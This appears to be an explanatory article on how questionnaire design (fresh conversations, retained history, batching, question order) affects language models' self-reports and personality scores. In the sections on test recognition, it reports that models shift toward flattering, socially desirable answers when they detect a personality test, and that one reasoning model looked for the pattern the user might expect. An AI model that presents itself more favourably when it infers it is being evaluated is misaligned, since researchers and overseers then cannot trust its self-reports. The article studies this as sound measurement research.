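# Asking a language model about itself in separate conversations: how earlier answers affect later ones

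## Why a model's earlier answers matter, and four ways to ask

A large language model is a program that extends a text one token (roughly a word or part of one) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people can ask them about themselves, including how outgoing they are, how sure they are of an answer and which tasks they would rather do. A self-report is an answer in which a model describes its own traits, preferences, states, knowledge or behaviour. For example, researchers ask models to state their confidence as a number, rate their own sentiment in welfare assessments and answer emotion questionnaires (Martorell and Bianchi, *Don't Ask*, 2026).

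Researchers rarely ask a model only one question. A personality inventory can have more than a hundred items, and researchers often check whether an answer means anything by asking again in another form and looking for agreement. It matters a good deal whether the questions are in the same conversation, because a model can then read its earlier answers when it gives later ones.

Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate, from 0 to 10, how much it likes debugging code and how much it likes writing product descriptions, and it answers 8 and 4. The researcher then offers it a choice between the two tasks, and it picks debugging. If this all happened in one conversation, the choice may not be independent evidence of a preference, because both ratings were in the text when the model chose. Even a model with no preference, which had produced the ratings more or less arbitrarily, could have compared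 them and picked the task with the higher one.

If a model's ratings are arbitrary and it makes its choices in separate conversations, each choice will match the ratings about half the time, so the probability of matching on all twenty pairs of tasks is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. In a shared conversation, the same model can match on all twenty just by reading its earlier ratings. A model with a real preference can also match on all twenty, so a perfect score barely distinguishes the two. A perfect score in separate conversations does rule out arbitrary ratings, but a model that has picked up from its training text the idea that AI assistants like coding would also match every time, whether or not it has a real preference.

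The rating and the choice in this example are two elicitation channels, or ways of getting evidence about the model. Free-text answers and observed behaviour are others. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, sorts the formats into structured tests, open-ended conversations and agentic simulations. Agreement across channels is the strongest evidence when the model can't see what it said or did in one channel while responding in another.

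### What a conversation is to a model

Chat software keeps a list of messages, which begins with the developer's fixed instructions (the system prompt) and continues with the user's and the model's turns. Each time the user writes something new, the software adds it to the list, sends the whole list to the model, and appends the model's reply. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout the conversation. At turn five, the model can refer to what it said at turn one because turn one is in the text it has just received.

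Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless because the developer always sends the full history. The guide adds that developers can write earlier assistant turns themselves instead of using Claude's actual replies. This lets experimenters give a model a past answer of their choosing and see how it responds next.

Some companies now store the conversation history for developers. Anthropic is testing such a feature, and OpenAI offers several. The model still has to process the history, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input again, even when the developer sends only the new message.

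A model's context window is the text it can read when it produces its next word, including its own earlier answers. (Developers also use the term for the maximum size of that text.) Models can look things up in this text, and they also pick up patterns from it. This is called in-context learning: examples in the context window change a model's answers without changing its weights. A questionnaire makes an unusually clean set of examples. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) shows the prompt for the third question of a survey when the earlier questions and answers stay in place. The prompt contains the first two questions, each with its options and the model's answer, followed by the third question with its answer left blank. Every question and answer is labelled "Question" or "Answer". The researchers point out that this resembles the standard way of teaching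 a model a task by example.

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier answers have this effect. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a 120-item personality test and included only its most recent question-and-answer pairs in the prompt, gradually increasing the number. The more pairs the prompt included, the closer the model's pattern of scores came to the one it produced with the full history. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, and the size of the effect may well differ in newer ones, but the prompt still has the same form.

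Carry-over is the effect of an earlier question or answer on a later answer in the same context window. Starting a new conversation removes it because the new context window does not contain the earlier text.

Survey researchers would like to be able to do this with people. Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023), in *Memory Effects*, asked members of a German online panel two questions about the environment, then about 20 minutes of other questions, and then asked them to reproduce their first answers. In 61% of cases they picked exactly the same point on an 11-point scale. The rate was 64% when respondents said they remembered and 44% when they said they didn't. The 44% is a baseline for how often people reproduce an answer because their opinion is stable or they guess correctly, so the 20-point gap is a rough estimate of how often they relied on memory. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory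 Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, found a rate of 60% and a gap of 17 points. They also tried to disrupt memory by having respondents spend one minute judging whether sentences were grammatical, but this made no difference to recall.

Human carry-over is also uneven. *Measurement*, a National Academies chapter on ageing and self-report, describes two survey questions on abortion. Their order shifted younger respondents' answers by 19.5 percentage points but had no visible effect on those aged 65 and older. Laboratory experiments suggest that the difference is due to declining working memory.

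Resetting a model is therefore different from interviewing a person again. A survey researcher has to wait, hoping that the respondent forgets the earlier answer before changing their mind. An experimenter can delete the text and return the model to the same starting point, with the same weights, as often as the budget allows, so every question can be asked first. The experimenter can ask for the rating first in a hundred conversations and for the choice first in a hundred others, while a human respondent can't answer in both orders from the same starting point even once.

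The drawback of using separate conversations is that repeated agreement means less for a model than for a person. Someone who gives the same answer a month later has kept an opinion through a month of other events, while a model has experienced nothing between two new conversations. Its agreement is closer to reproducibility than to persistence, though it is still useful evidence that the answer comes from the weights and the prompt rather than from a transcript.

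### Four designs

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, distinguishes three ways of presenting the questions: battery, sequential and single-item. Names vary in this field, and more descriptive ones are single-call questionnaire, retained history and fresh conversation, respectively. Martorell and Bianchi use a fourth design, the forked question, which starts from an existing conversation.

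In the table, I stands for the fixed instructions, q₁ to qₙ for the questions, a₁ to aₙ for the answers, and C for an existing conversation up to the point where the researcher asks a question.

| Design | How it works | What the model can read when it answers question k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-call questionnaire | All questions in one prompt, all answers in one reply | I, all the questions q₁ … qₙ, and the answers a₁ … aₖ₋₁ it has just written |
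| Retained history | One question per turn, nothing removed | I, q₁, a₁, …, qₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, qₖ |
| Fresh conversation | A new conversation for every question | I, qₖ |
| Forked question | A question added to a copy of C; the researcher records the answer and discards the copy | I, C, qₖ |

For a conversation with retained history, Sandhan and colleagues write the response at step t as rₜ = f(qₜ, Hₜ₋₁), where qₜ is the current question and Hₜ₋₁ is the list of all earlier questions and responses. In a fresh conversation, this list is empty.

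In a single-call questionnaire, the model writes its reply from left to right, so its answer to question 3 is already in its context window when it gets to question 4, just as with retained history. But the model has also seen all the questions before it starts answering, so question 40 can affect its answer to question 1.

Forking needs no special feature. The software sends a copy of the conversation with one extra message, saves the reply, and at the next turn sends the original. Martorell and Bianchi did this at every turn of 800 ten-turn conversations between a simulated user and one of eight models. Their extra message asked the model, for instance, to rate how happy it was "right now", from 0 to 9. Neither the question nor the rating entered the conversation, so later turns held no trace of either, and they could put several other questions at the same point without any of them touching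 the rest. (The question can still disturb the very state it asks about, because the model reads it before giving the rating.)

Fresh conversations aren't always the right choice, because sometimes the researcher wants to study the effect of the conversation itself. A model's rating after ten turns with an abusive user measures something different from its rating with nothing before it. For ordinary requests, as opposed to self-reports, *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) found that an estimated 44.7% of answers differed materially when the model got only the last user message instead of the whole conversation (95% interval 33.8% to 56.1%). The answers with full context also scored higher for satisfaction, 3.80 against 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. Some of these differences are presumably just due to missing information, but it would still be a mistake to treat the isolated answer as the true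 one and the answer in context as a distortion of it.

Researchers have disagreed about this from early on. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) set up its prompts so that the content of one test item could not influence the response to another, citing measurement error from item order. *Can ChatGPT Assess Human Personalities?* (2023) deliberately kept a "continuous testing context" to encourage coherent answers. That seems reasonable for describing how a model behaves over a long interview, but the design partly produces the coherence that might later be taken as evidence of a stable personality.

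Published descriptions do not always make clear which design a study used. For example, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) presented the items one after another in a fixed order and disabled memory and contextual carry-over "where supported", so how much one item could affect the next would depend on the system under test.

### What can move a later answer

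The model that rated debugging at 8 and then chose it may really prefer debugging. The earlier exchange could also have influenced the choice in several ways, and these call for different remedies.

One is the wording of the earlier question, which can make a topic prominent or suggest a standard of comparison. The rating question would have brought up debugging and liking even if the model had never replied.

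The model's own earlier answer can also affect later ones. To separate this effect from that of the wording, a researcher has to keep the earlier question the same and change only the reply. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asks the model a question such as "Is chess a sport?", fills in its reply as either Yes or No, and then asks a different question about chess. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from the first answer. Armstrong ran 3,600 ordered pairs of questions, covering 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, on 22 models, and found that the forced reply does shift the next one. These questions are about the world rather than the model, but the same procedure can be used for questions about the model.

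Sandhan and colleagues used a blunter method with their personality test. Their models chose the middle option, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", only two or three times in 120 items. The researchers then falsified the history so that the model appeared to have given that answer to every previous item. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo now chose it 30–35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely. The false answers in the transcript were enough to cause the change, even though none of the models had held that view.

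The remaining influence is the model's inference that it is being tested. Thirty questionnaire items in a row make this obvious, and a model trained on a lot of text about tests may then answer the way a good test-taker would. The model can infer this from the general look of the text, without any particular earlier question or answer.

A fresh conversation removes the earlier question's wording and the model's earlier answer, but it only weakens the model's inference that it is being tested. Although the series of items is gone, the remaining text can still reveal the test, often explicitly. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), the neutral prompt contains a single item and opens with "You are completing a psychometric questionnaire." In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), the system prompt for one set of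 runs begins "You are asked a series of judgment questions." Even without such an announcement, a model may recognise a well-known personality item from its training text.

Cues like these are a form of residual leakage, which is influence shared by several measurements made in separate conversations. If every prompt says it is a psychological test, and the model presents itself more favourably on such tests, its answers will agree with one another for that reason. Any habit in the weights, such as a tendency to give agreeable answers, has the same effect. Separate conversations keep earlier answers from influencing later ones, but they don't remove these shared causes.

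Content from earlier conversations can also leak into new ones in a more mundane way, through a product's memory. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on long-term memory in assistants, describes how this usually works. The system stores short statements about the user and inserts them into the prompt ahead of the user's message in each new session. The model's weights don't change, but some of the old conversation's content returns to the context window. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested six recent Claude and GPT models and found that a stored preference for a news outlet made that outlet 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited, depending on the outlet. An irrelevant placebo memory had no detectable effect.

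A new chat in a consumer app is therefore not always a fresh conversation. With chat-history memory switched on, ChatGPT may add information from past conversations to new ones, according to OpenAI. Even a temporary chat can draw on existing memories and custom instructions unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, although OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* recommended temporary chats for conversations that neither use nor update memory. Researchers who send the complete list of messages themselves through a developer interface can at least check what their own side put in it.

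## Two questions in two orders: from a Gallup poll to a language model

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. Half got the Clinton question first, and the other half got the Gore question first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, use this poll as their main example of an order effect, in which answers to a question differ depending on whether it comes before or after another.

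When the question about Clinton came first, 50% of respondents called him honest and 60% called Gore honest. When the question about Gore came first, 68% called him honest and 57% called Clinton honest. Coming second raised Clinton's rating by 7 points and lowered Gore's by 8. The gap between the two men was 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second.

Neither 50% nor 57% is the true figure for Clinton. The 50% corresponds to a language model's answer in a fresh conversation, because those respondents had not yet been asked about Gore.

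### Why an earlier question pulls or pushes

Answering one question can remind people to be fair, which makes their next answer more like their first. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist news reporters. The figure was 73% among people who had first been asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. Someone who has just claimed a right for their own side may find it awkward to deny it to the other. Survey researchers call this the norm of evenhandedness.

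If that explanation is right, the effect should appear only when people favour one side to begin with. Stark and colleagues tested this between 2013 and 2015 by repeating a 1947 American poll experiment in 11 samples. The poll asked whether businesses and labour unions should be free to spend money on election campaigns. In 1947, support for businesses rose from 13% to 24% when the union question came first, and support for unions fell from 23% to 16% when the business question came first. In seven of the new samples, people favoured one side, and the expected effect appeared in all of these except Iceland. In the other four, people rated the two sides about equally, and the order made no difference.

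The Clinton–Gore shift has a similar explanation. Wang and Busemeyer attribute it to a general belief that the two men were much alike, so a respondent who had just judged one had a reason to judge the other similarly.

An earlier question can also push a later answer away from the earlier answer. In a 1979 survey, 61% of Americans would have allowed abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children, but only 48% would when they had first been asked about a serious defect in the baby. One explanation, subtraction, is that respondents assume the new question excludes the case they have just dealt with. Another, perceptual contrast, is that a moderately good reason looks weak next to a very strong one. Both explanations work only if people find the birth defect a stronger reason, but Stark and colleagues found the same effect in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people accepted the two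 reasons about equally often. Researchers can reproduce the effect in most countries but can't fully explain it.

Pew Research Center found a contrast effect in its own questions about government spending, and left the trend on its Social Security and Medicare question out of the report because the surrounding questions had changed since the previous survey. Question order may affect comparisons between countries less than it affects the levels of support themselves. In the data from Stark and colleagues, the countries' levels of support when a question came first correlated at 0.91 or more with their levels when it came second.

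### A model in which people repeat themselves

A much simpler mechanism can also make the two answers more alike, and it requires no views about fairness or similarity. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang works out what happens if respondents repeat their first answer with probability r and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first.

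Let a be the share who say yes to question A when it comes first, and b the share who say yes to question B when it comes first. If B comes after A, its "yes" rate is

r × a + (1 − r) × b = b + r × (a − b).

The rate moves from b towards a by a fraction r of the gap between them. In the Gallup poll the gap is 18 points. Gore's rating moved by 8 points, which gives r = 8/18, or about 0.44, and Clinton's moved by 7, which gives about 0.39. These estimates are close, as they should be if the same r applies to both ratings.

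The model also predicts how often people give one "yes" and one "no". This can't happen when they copy, so the probability of disagreement is

(1 − r) × [a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × b].

The part in square brackets is the disagreement that two independent answers would produce. It is 0.50 when a = 0.50 and b = 0.68, so with r at about 0.42, the predicted disagreement is about 0.29. The observed figure was roughly 0.22.

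The 0.22 comes only from respondents who answered yes or no to both questions, whereas the percentages above are shares of all respondents. Wang and Busemeyer also give the rates for the smaller group, and there the fit is worse. Clinton's rate rises from 53% to 59% and Gore's falls from 76% to 67%, so r is about 0.23 for Clinton and 0.42 for Gore. (Each shift has a standard error of about 3 points, which could explain the difference.) Using the average r raises the predicted disagreement to about 0.32.

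The model predicts too much disagreement because it treats the fresh answers as independent, when people's opinions of Clinton and Gore were correlated. A loyal Democrat probably trusted both men and a loyal Republican neither, and they would have said so even in two separate interviews. Suppose that 33% of people would have given different answers in separate interviews, instead of the 48% that independence implies. With r at about one third, disagreement in a shared interview would then be 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.22, as observed. The 33% is the value that makes the numbers fit, so this doesn't confirm the model. But it shows that two answers can agree because of carry-over, a common cause, or both, and we can't tell which from the rate of agreement alone.

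Repetition does not explain human order effects well in general. It can only bring two ratings closer together, but in a 1995 Gallup poll about the Republican politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the gap between their ratings was 21 points when each was asked about first and 31 points when each was asked about second. Kang also cites a 2014 study by Wang and colleagues, which tested a repetition model on many surveys. Under that model, the shifts should have been proportional to the gaps, but the correlation was only 0.04. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds to that study with a class of repeat-choice models, so the dispute about human order effects continued.

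### What separate conversations can't recover

Suppose a researcher asks a language model about Clinton in 500 new conversations and about Gore in 500 others. This gives estimates of a and b without any carry-over. It does not give the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of answers (yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no) would occur within one conversation, because each conversation contains only one of the two answers. The researcher could multiply the two rates to estimate how often each combination would occur, but as Kang points out, this assumes the answers are independent.

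Asking each question in a fresh conversation can hide a lot about how the answers are related. Imagine two models that each answer yes to either question half of the time in fresh conversations. When both questions share a conversation, one model always gives the same answer twice and the other always switches. We couldn't tell these models apart from their answers in fresh conversations. Even with the rates from the smaller Gallup group, 53% and 76%, the two answers could differ anywhere from 23% to 70% of the time.

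An interviewer who interviews people on two separate occasions knows which two answers came from the same person. Answers from separate conversations with a language model can't be paired this way. If the model's weights and prompt are fixed, each conversation is another draw from the same distribution.

Researchers can restore part of the link by giving the model a persona, a description of someone to play. If the prompts in two conversations describe the same 70-year-old farmer, the researcher can pair the two answers. This recovers the correlation that comes from the description, but not the correlation that comes from details the model makes up. If its first answer implies that the farmer has no smartphone, the other conversation starts without that detail.

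Whether the loss matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. It doesn't matter for a model's average rating of a task, or for a comparison of two models on the same item. It also doesn't matter for testing whether tasks with higher ratings are chosen more often, because that correlation is calculated across tasks. The researcher needs one average rating and one choice rate per task, and both can come from separate conversations.

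The joint distribution is needed to find out how often a model contradicts itself within a conversation, or whether a high first rating tends to be followed by more high ratings. It is also needed to calculate conditional rates. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answer a Korean media survey as thousands of invented people. Among YouTube users, 73% of real respondents also used short-form video, compared with 42.5% of Gemini's personas.

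Even here, the separate rates can sometimes narrow the conditional rate to a small range. In the real survey, 93% of the people who got these questions used YouTube and 70% used short-form video, so between 68% and 75% of the YouTube users must have used short-form video. The joint distribution adds the most information when both rates are near 50%.

Researchers who do need it have to ask the questions in the same conversation, preferably in both orders, and accept that their measurements will include carry-over.

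### The QQ equality and a test on Qwen

Kang's main test compares the disagreement in the two orders. Write D(A, B) for the probability that the answers differ when A comes first, and D(B, A) for the same probability when B comes first. The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", is

D(A, B) = D(B, A).

In the Clinton–Gore poll, the two sides of the equality were 0.221 and 0.225, even though the individual ratings had moved by several points. Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which giving an answer changes the state that produces the next one. The later study by Wang and colleagues found that the equality held closely across 72 data sets. According to Inside Science, these were four Gallup polls, 66 Pew surveys and two experiments.

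One of the Gallup polls did not fit the pattern. Interviewers asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, and people gave different answers for the two players 34% of the time in one order and 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer had expected this because the interviewers read out some background about each player before asking about him, so people heard new information between their two answers.

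The repetition model satisfies the equality exactly, since swapping a and b leaves the formula for disagreement unchanged, so answers can satisfy the equality without anything quantum going on. Repetition breaks the equality if, for example, respondents are more likely to repeat a "yes" than a "no" and the two questions have different first-position rates. So a violation in a language model could, in principle, reveal something about how its earlier answers affect later ones.

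Kang tried this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old surveys, three were versions of these with different names, and five were new. Kang read off the probability that the model gave to each of the two permitted answers, rather than sampling answers. Kang then wrote each possible answer into the conversation as the model's own turn, asked the other question, and read off the probabilities again. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probabilities of the second answers that follow it gives the joint distribution for that order.

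The probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1. Kang counted a pair as saturated if one answer had a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated. Kang then told the model to answer as an average American adult in the year of the original survey. This was possible for eight pairs, seven of which were saturated.

The answer labels also affected the results. For 13 of the pairs, the model had to answer with the letter A or B, and Kang ran each pair with both assignments of letters to answers. In four of the 13, the equality held under one assignment and failed under the other. The Clinton–Gore pair failed under both, but in opposite directions. The difference between the two sides of the equality was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, compared with −0.003 among Gallup's respondents. Since the letter has no bearing on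 whether Clinton is honest, question order can't be the only cause of these differences.

Saturation also limits the conclusions. In a poll, a 7-point shift means that an earlier question changed the answers of a small part of a varied population. A model that is 99.9% certain of its answer behaves more like a single respondent with a firm opinion. An earlier question may weaken its leaning without any visible effect, or reverse its answer and produce a shift of nearly 100 points. If the model answers yes to both questions almost every time, copying the earlier answer and answering afresh give the same result, so the results fit any value of r.

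Even when the equality holds, it can settle little, as one pair of questions shows. The model never said yes to question B when B came first, but it said yes 39% of the time when B followed question A, and its two answers always matched. The repetition formula gives exactly this result with r = 1. But the pair was about reciprocal treatment, where the norm of evenhandedness would also produce matching answers. The 39% is an average of about 68% under one assignment of letters and 9% under the other.

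These results come from one model with 4 billion parameters and one way of reading its answers. Larger models, or formats such as ratings from 0 to 10, may give more varied responses. Kang recommends checking for saturation and swapping the labels before interpreting a distribution of answers, which seems right for self-reports too. If a model answers a question the same way 99.9% of the time, a researcher who finds no order effect learns very little about carry-over.

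### Thirty-six questions in random order

Personas are one way to get more variation, and Kim and Cho used them to test the effect of question order on a full questionnaire. They had originally put all 36 items in a single prompt, always in the same order, and Gemini had answered them in one reply. They then reran the questionnaire for 1,141 personas, three times in the original order and once with the items shuffled differently for each persona.

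The repeats in the original order are essential because Gemini's answers vary between runs even with an identical prompt. Kim and Cho compared eight yes/no items about media and AI use. Depending on the item, the answer changed for up to 14% of personas between two fixed-order runs, and for up to 32% between a fixed-order run and the shuffled run.

Both maxima come from the item on short-form video. Its "yes" rate rose from 33% in the fixed order to 60% in random order, compared with 70% in the real survey. Kim and Cho suggest that the low figure in the fixed order may be partly due to the item's position, straight after the ones on streaming services and YouTube. Other items changed much less. Paid subscriptions rose from 40% to 50% and use of generative AI from 41% to 47%, while use of streaming services showed no significant change. YouTube use stayed at 100% in every run, so that item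 could only have shown a decrease.

Shuffling reduced the average error against the real survey only from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and the items that had been too high or too low remained so. Earlier items could still affect later ones because each item shared a prompt with 35 others. Shuffling only spread their influence more evenly across the personas. Kim and Cho did not ask the items one at a time, so we can't tell from their data whether 33% or 60% is closer to what Gemini would answer about short-form video in a fresh conversation.

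## A personality questionnaire asked singly, in batches and in one conversation

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many questions a model got in one prompt, whereas shuffling a questionnaire changes only their order. They gave language models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of one to 20 items, and started a new session for every batch so that earlier batches couldn't affect later ones. The batches therefore ranged from a single question in a fresh conversation to a short questionnaire in one prompt.

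The questionnaire measures the Big Five, five traits that psychologists often use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad). Each item is a short statement, and the model rates how well the statement describes it on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreeing with some items counts against the trait, so researchers reverse those ratings, turning a 5 into a 1, before averaging the ratings for each trait.

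Most people would rather be low in neuroticism and high in the other four traits. Psychologists call the tendency to answer in the more flattering direction social desirability bias.

### One question against twenty

As the batch size rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the flattering end on all five traits. Two of the traits are shown here.

| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change | Change in human standard deviations |
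| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −0.85 | 1.11 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +0.77 | 1.20 |

The average shift across the five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a person of average agreeableness who moved up by that much would pass about 38% of the population.

All the other models moved in the same direction, including versions of Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2, and the larger and newer ones moved further. Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 standard deviations. All of these models are old by now. (The paper dates its experiments to August–December 2023, which can't be right for all of them, because the Claude 3 versions carry a date in February 2024.)

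Researchers sometimes choose a batch size for practical reasons. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), the researchers first put all 120 items in a single request, but DeepSeek's model returned only about 50 answers. They then split the questionnaire into six groups of 20, the same batch size that shifted GPT-4's scores by 1.20 standard deviations.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compares giving a model a whole questionnaire in one prompt with giving it one item per prompt. It warns that a model may ignore part of the long prompt or pay less attention to each item. Even a model that reads every item carefully may answer differently than it would one item at a time, because of what the items reveal together.

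### How a model can tell that it is taking a test

In a bigger batch, the model sees more questions, it can read the ratings it has already written in its reply, and the purpose of the questions becomes more obvious. Salecha and colleagues ran several tests to find out which of these changes was responsible, and their results point mainly to the purpose becoming more obvious.

The researchers first showed the models five randomly chosen items and asked where the items came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. The models that recognised the survey more often also tended to shift their scores more. This correlation is weak evidence, since it covers only a few models and the more capable ones could differ from the rest in many other ways.

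In a more direct test, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey and then gave it only one item. Its scores shifted about as much as when it answered items in batches of five without being told. Carry-over can't explain this, because the prompt contained no other items and no earlier answers. A model can therefore recognise a test and change its answers even when the items don't share a conversation.

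Recognition may not explain the whole shift in batches of 20. GPT-4 already recognised the survey nearly every time from five items, so if 20 items shift its scores more than five do, something else probably contributes.

Simple copying of ratings probably doesn't explain the change in GPT-4's scores, which moved away from the middle of the scale. If a model kept repeating the rating 4 and half the items for each trait were reversed, it would score 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3, the middle of the scale. But none of these tests rules out that a model carries over a flattering description of itself instead of a number. For example, answering that it is calm under pressure could make it more likely to answer next that it rarely gets upset.

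Salecha and colleagues also checked whether the models tend to agree with statements. They rewrote the questionnaire so that agreement always counted towards the trait, and GPT-4's shift hardly changed, at 1.15 standard deviations. When they rewrote it with negations so that agreement always counted against the trait, the shift fell to 0.54. A tendency to agree may therefore account for part of the effect, but not all.

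Paraphrasing the items made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a model having memorised their exact wording. It may still depend on training data about personality tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) warns that models can recognise items from well-known inventories and may reproduce the profile that the scientific literature would predict.

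The order of the items made little difference either. Salecha and colleagues tried the original order, a fully random order, and a random order within each trait. This fits the recognition explanation, because nearly any handful of personality items is enough to identify the test. A study can therefore find no order effect even though the presence of the other questions has changed every answer.

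Studies that ask every item in a fresh conversation avoid carry-over. But if each prompt begins by saying that it is a psychological questionnaire, the announcement test suggests that this opening line may shift the answers about as much as putting five items together would.

The single-item scores may not measure GPT-4's personality any more accurately than the batch scores do. All five single-item scores were between 2.87 and 3.64, fairly close to the middle of the scale. A model could get such scores by often choosing the neutral option, or by agreeing with both a statement and its opposite, and neither pattern would reveal much about its personality. The experiment still shows that batch size changes the scores, even if neither set is accurate.

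### Newer models and flattering answers

No one seems to have published a repeat of the batch experiment on recent models. In a related experiment, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*). Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire as 50 invented people, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

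On a seven-point rating scale, the second instruction moved every model towards the flattering end on all five traits. The effects were about as large as those in people told to fake a good personality. These models can evidently identify the flattering answers and produce them on request. Salecha and colleagues studied whether the older models also do so without being asked, when they detect that they are taking a test.

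Okada and colleagues also tried pairing statements about different traits that were almost equally flattering and asking which was more accurate. The statements in a pair differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale of desirability, so a model could not look good simply by agreeing with everything. With this format, the shift was much smaller for most models but still noticeable in some.

The paired format recovered the traits that the researchers had given the invented people somewhat less well, though most correlations stayed at 0.50 or higher. Part of this loss may be due to having less data, because the same 60 statements produced 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. The format changes only the question, so researchers can also use it in fresh conversations, which would address two different problems at once.

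### 120 questions with and without a history

In *CAPE*, Sandhan and colleagues object to isolated questions altogether. They call the usual procedure a "Disney World test" because it leaves out the conversational history that a model has in real use. They gave seven models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, once with a fresh conversation for every item and once with all the earlier items and answers retained.

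Their main interest was consistency. Each model took the test three times while the researchers varied something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answer options. They then counted the items that got the same score in all three runs. These are the percentages for GPT-4-Turbo:

| What differed between the three runs | Fresh conversations | Retained history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 84.17% | 92.50% |
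| Order of the answer options | 45.00% | 90.83% |
| Wording of the answer options | 69.17% | 92.50% |
| Wording of the items | 54.17% | 85.00% |
| Wording of the instruction | 52.50% | 32.50% |

The researchers also varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Across the seven models and five kinds of variation, agreement rose when models retained the conversation history in 26 of the 35 comparisons, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. When the order of the answer options varied, agreement rose in all seven models.

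The drop for instruction wording is the exception. Sandhan and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4-Turbo's heavy training in following instructions, which may make it react to small differences between them. But conversation history could also cause the drop by itself. Suppose a model answers the first item afresh and then repeats that answer 119 times. If all three runs begin with the same answer, they agree on every item, but if a different instruction changes the first answer in one run, the three runs agree on none.

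Real models copy far less than this, but the principle still applies. Retained history keeps runs similar if they start alike, but may make them diverge further if they start differently. So it isn't surprising that other models reacted differently to the same three instructions. Agreement rose from 13.33% to 76.67% in Llama-3.3-70B but fell from 39.17% to 16.67% in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

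The wording of the instruction can affect scores even when each question is asked in isolation. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) compared three instructions with the same meaning and found significantly different scores. GPT-4-Turbo's answers in fresh conversations also varied with the instruction, with only 52.50% of items getting the same score under all three.

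One result in the paper's appendix goes strongly against its main finding. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its three runs agreed on 64.17% of items with fresh conversations, but on only 14.17% with retained history. Sandhan and colleagues suggest that the model overanalysed the transcript, sometimes looking for the pattern that the user might expect and sometimes following the majority of its earlier answers. They left the model out of the main experiments for this reason. That was perhaps defensible when reasoning models were new, but they are now common, so this result may be more relevant than the seven in the main experiments.

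### Following a false history

Sandhan and colleagues' test with falsified earlier answers helps to explain the extra consistency. When every earlier answer in the transcript was the neutral option, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose that option for a little more than a quarter of the items, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it every time.

Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models answer partly from an intrinsic personality and the other two purely from the history. The conclusion about the other two seems too strong. A long run of identical neutral answers is a more striking pattern than any of these models would normally produce, and a model could reasonably infer from it that the neutral option is required. The conclusion about the GPT models isn't secure either, because they might be worse at detecting the pattern or less likely to follow it.

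Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that followed the false history completely, also changed their answers least when Sandhan and colleagues switched from fresh conversations to a real history. The GPT models changed more, GPT-3.5-Turbo most of all. A model can follow its history and still change little if its earlier answers are similar to what it would say anyway. A small difference between the two designs therefore doesn't show that a model ignores its history. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the history, as Sandhan and colleagues did.

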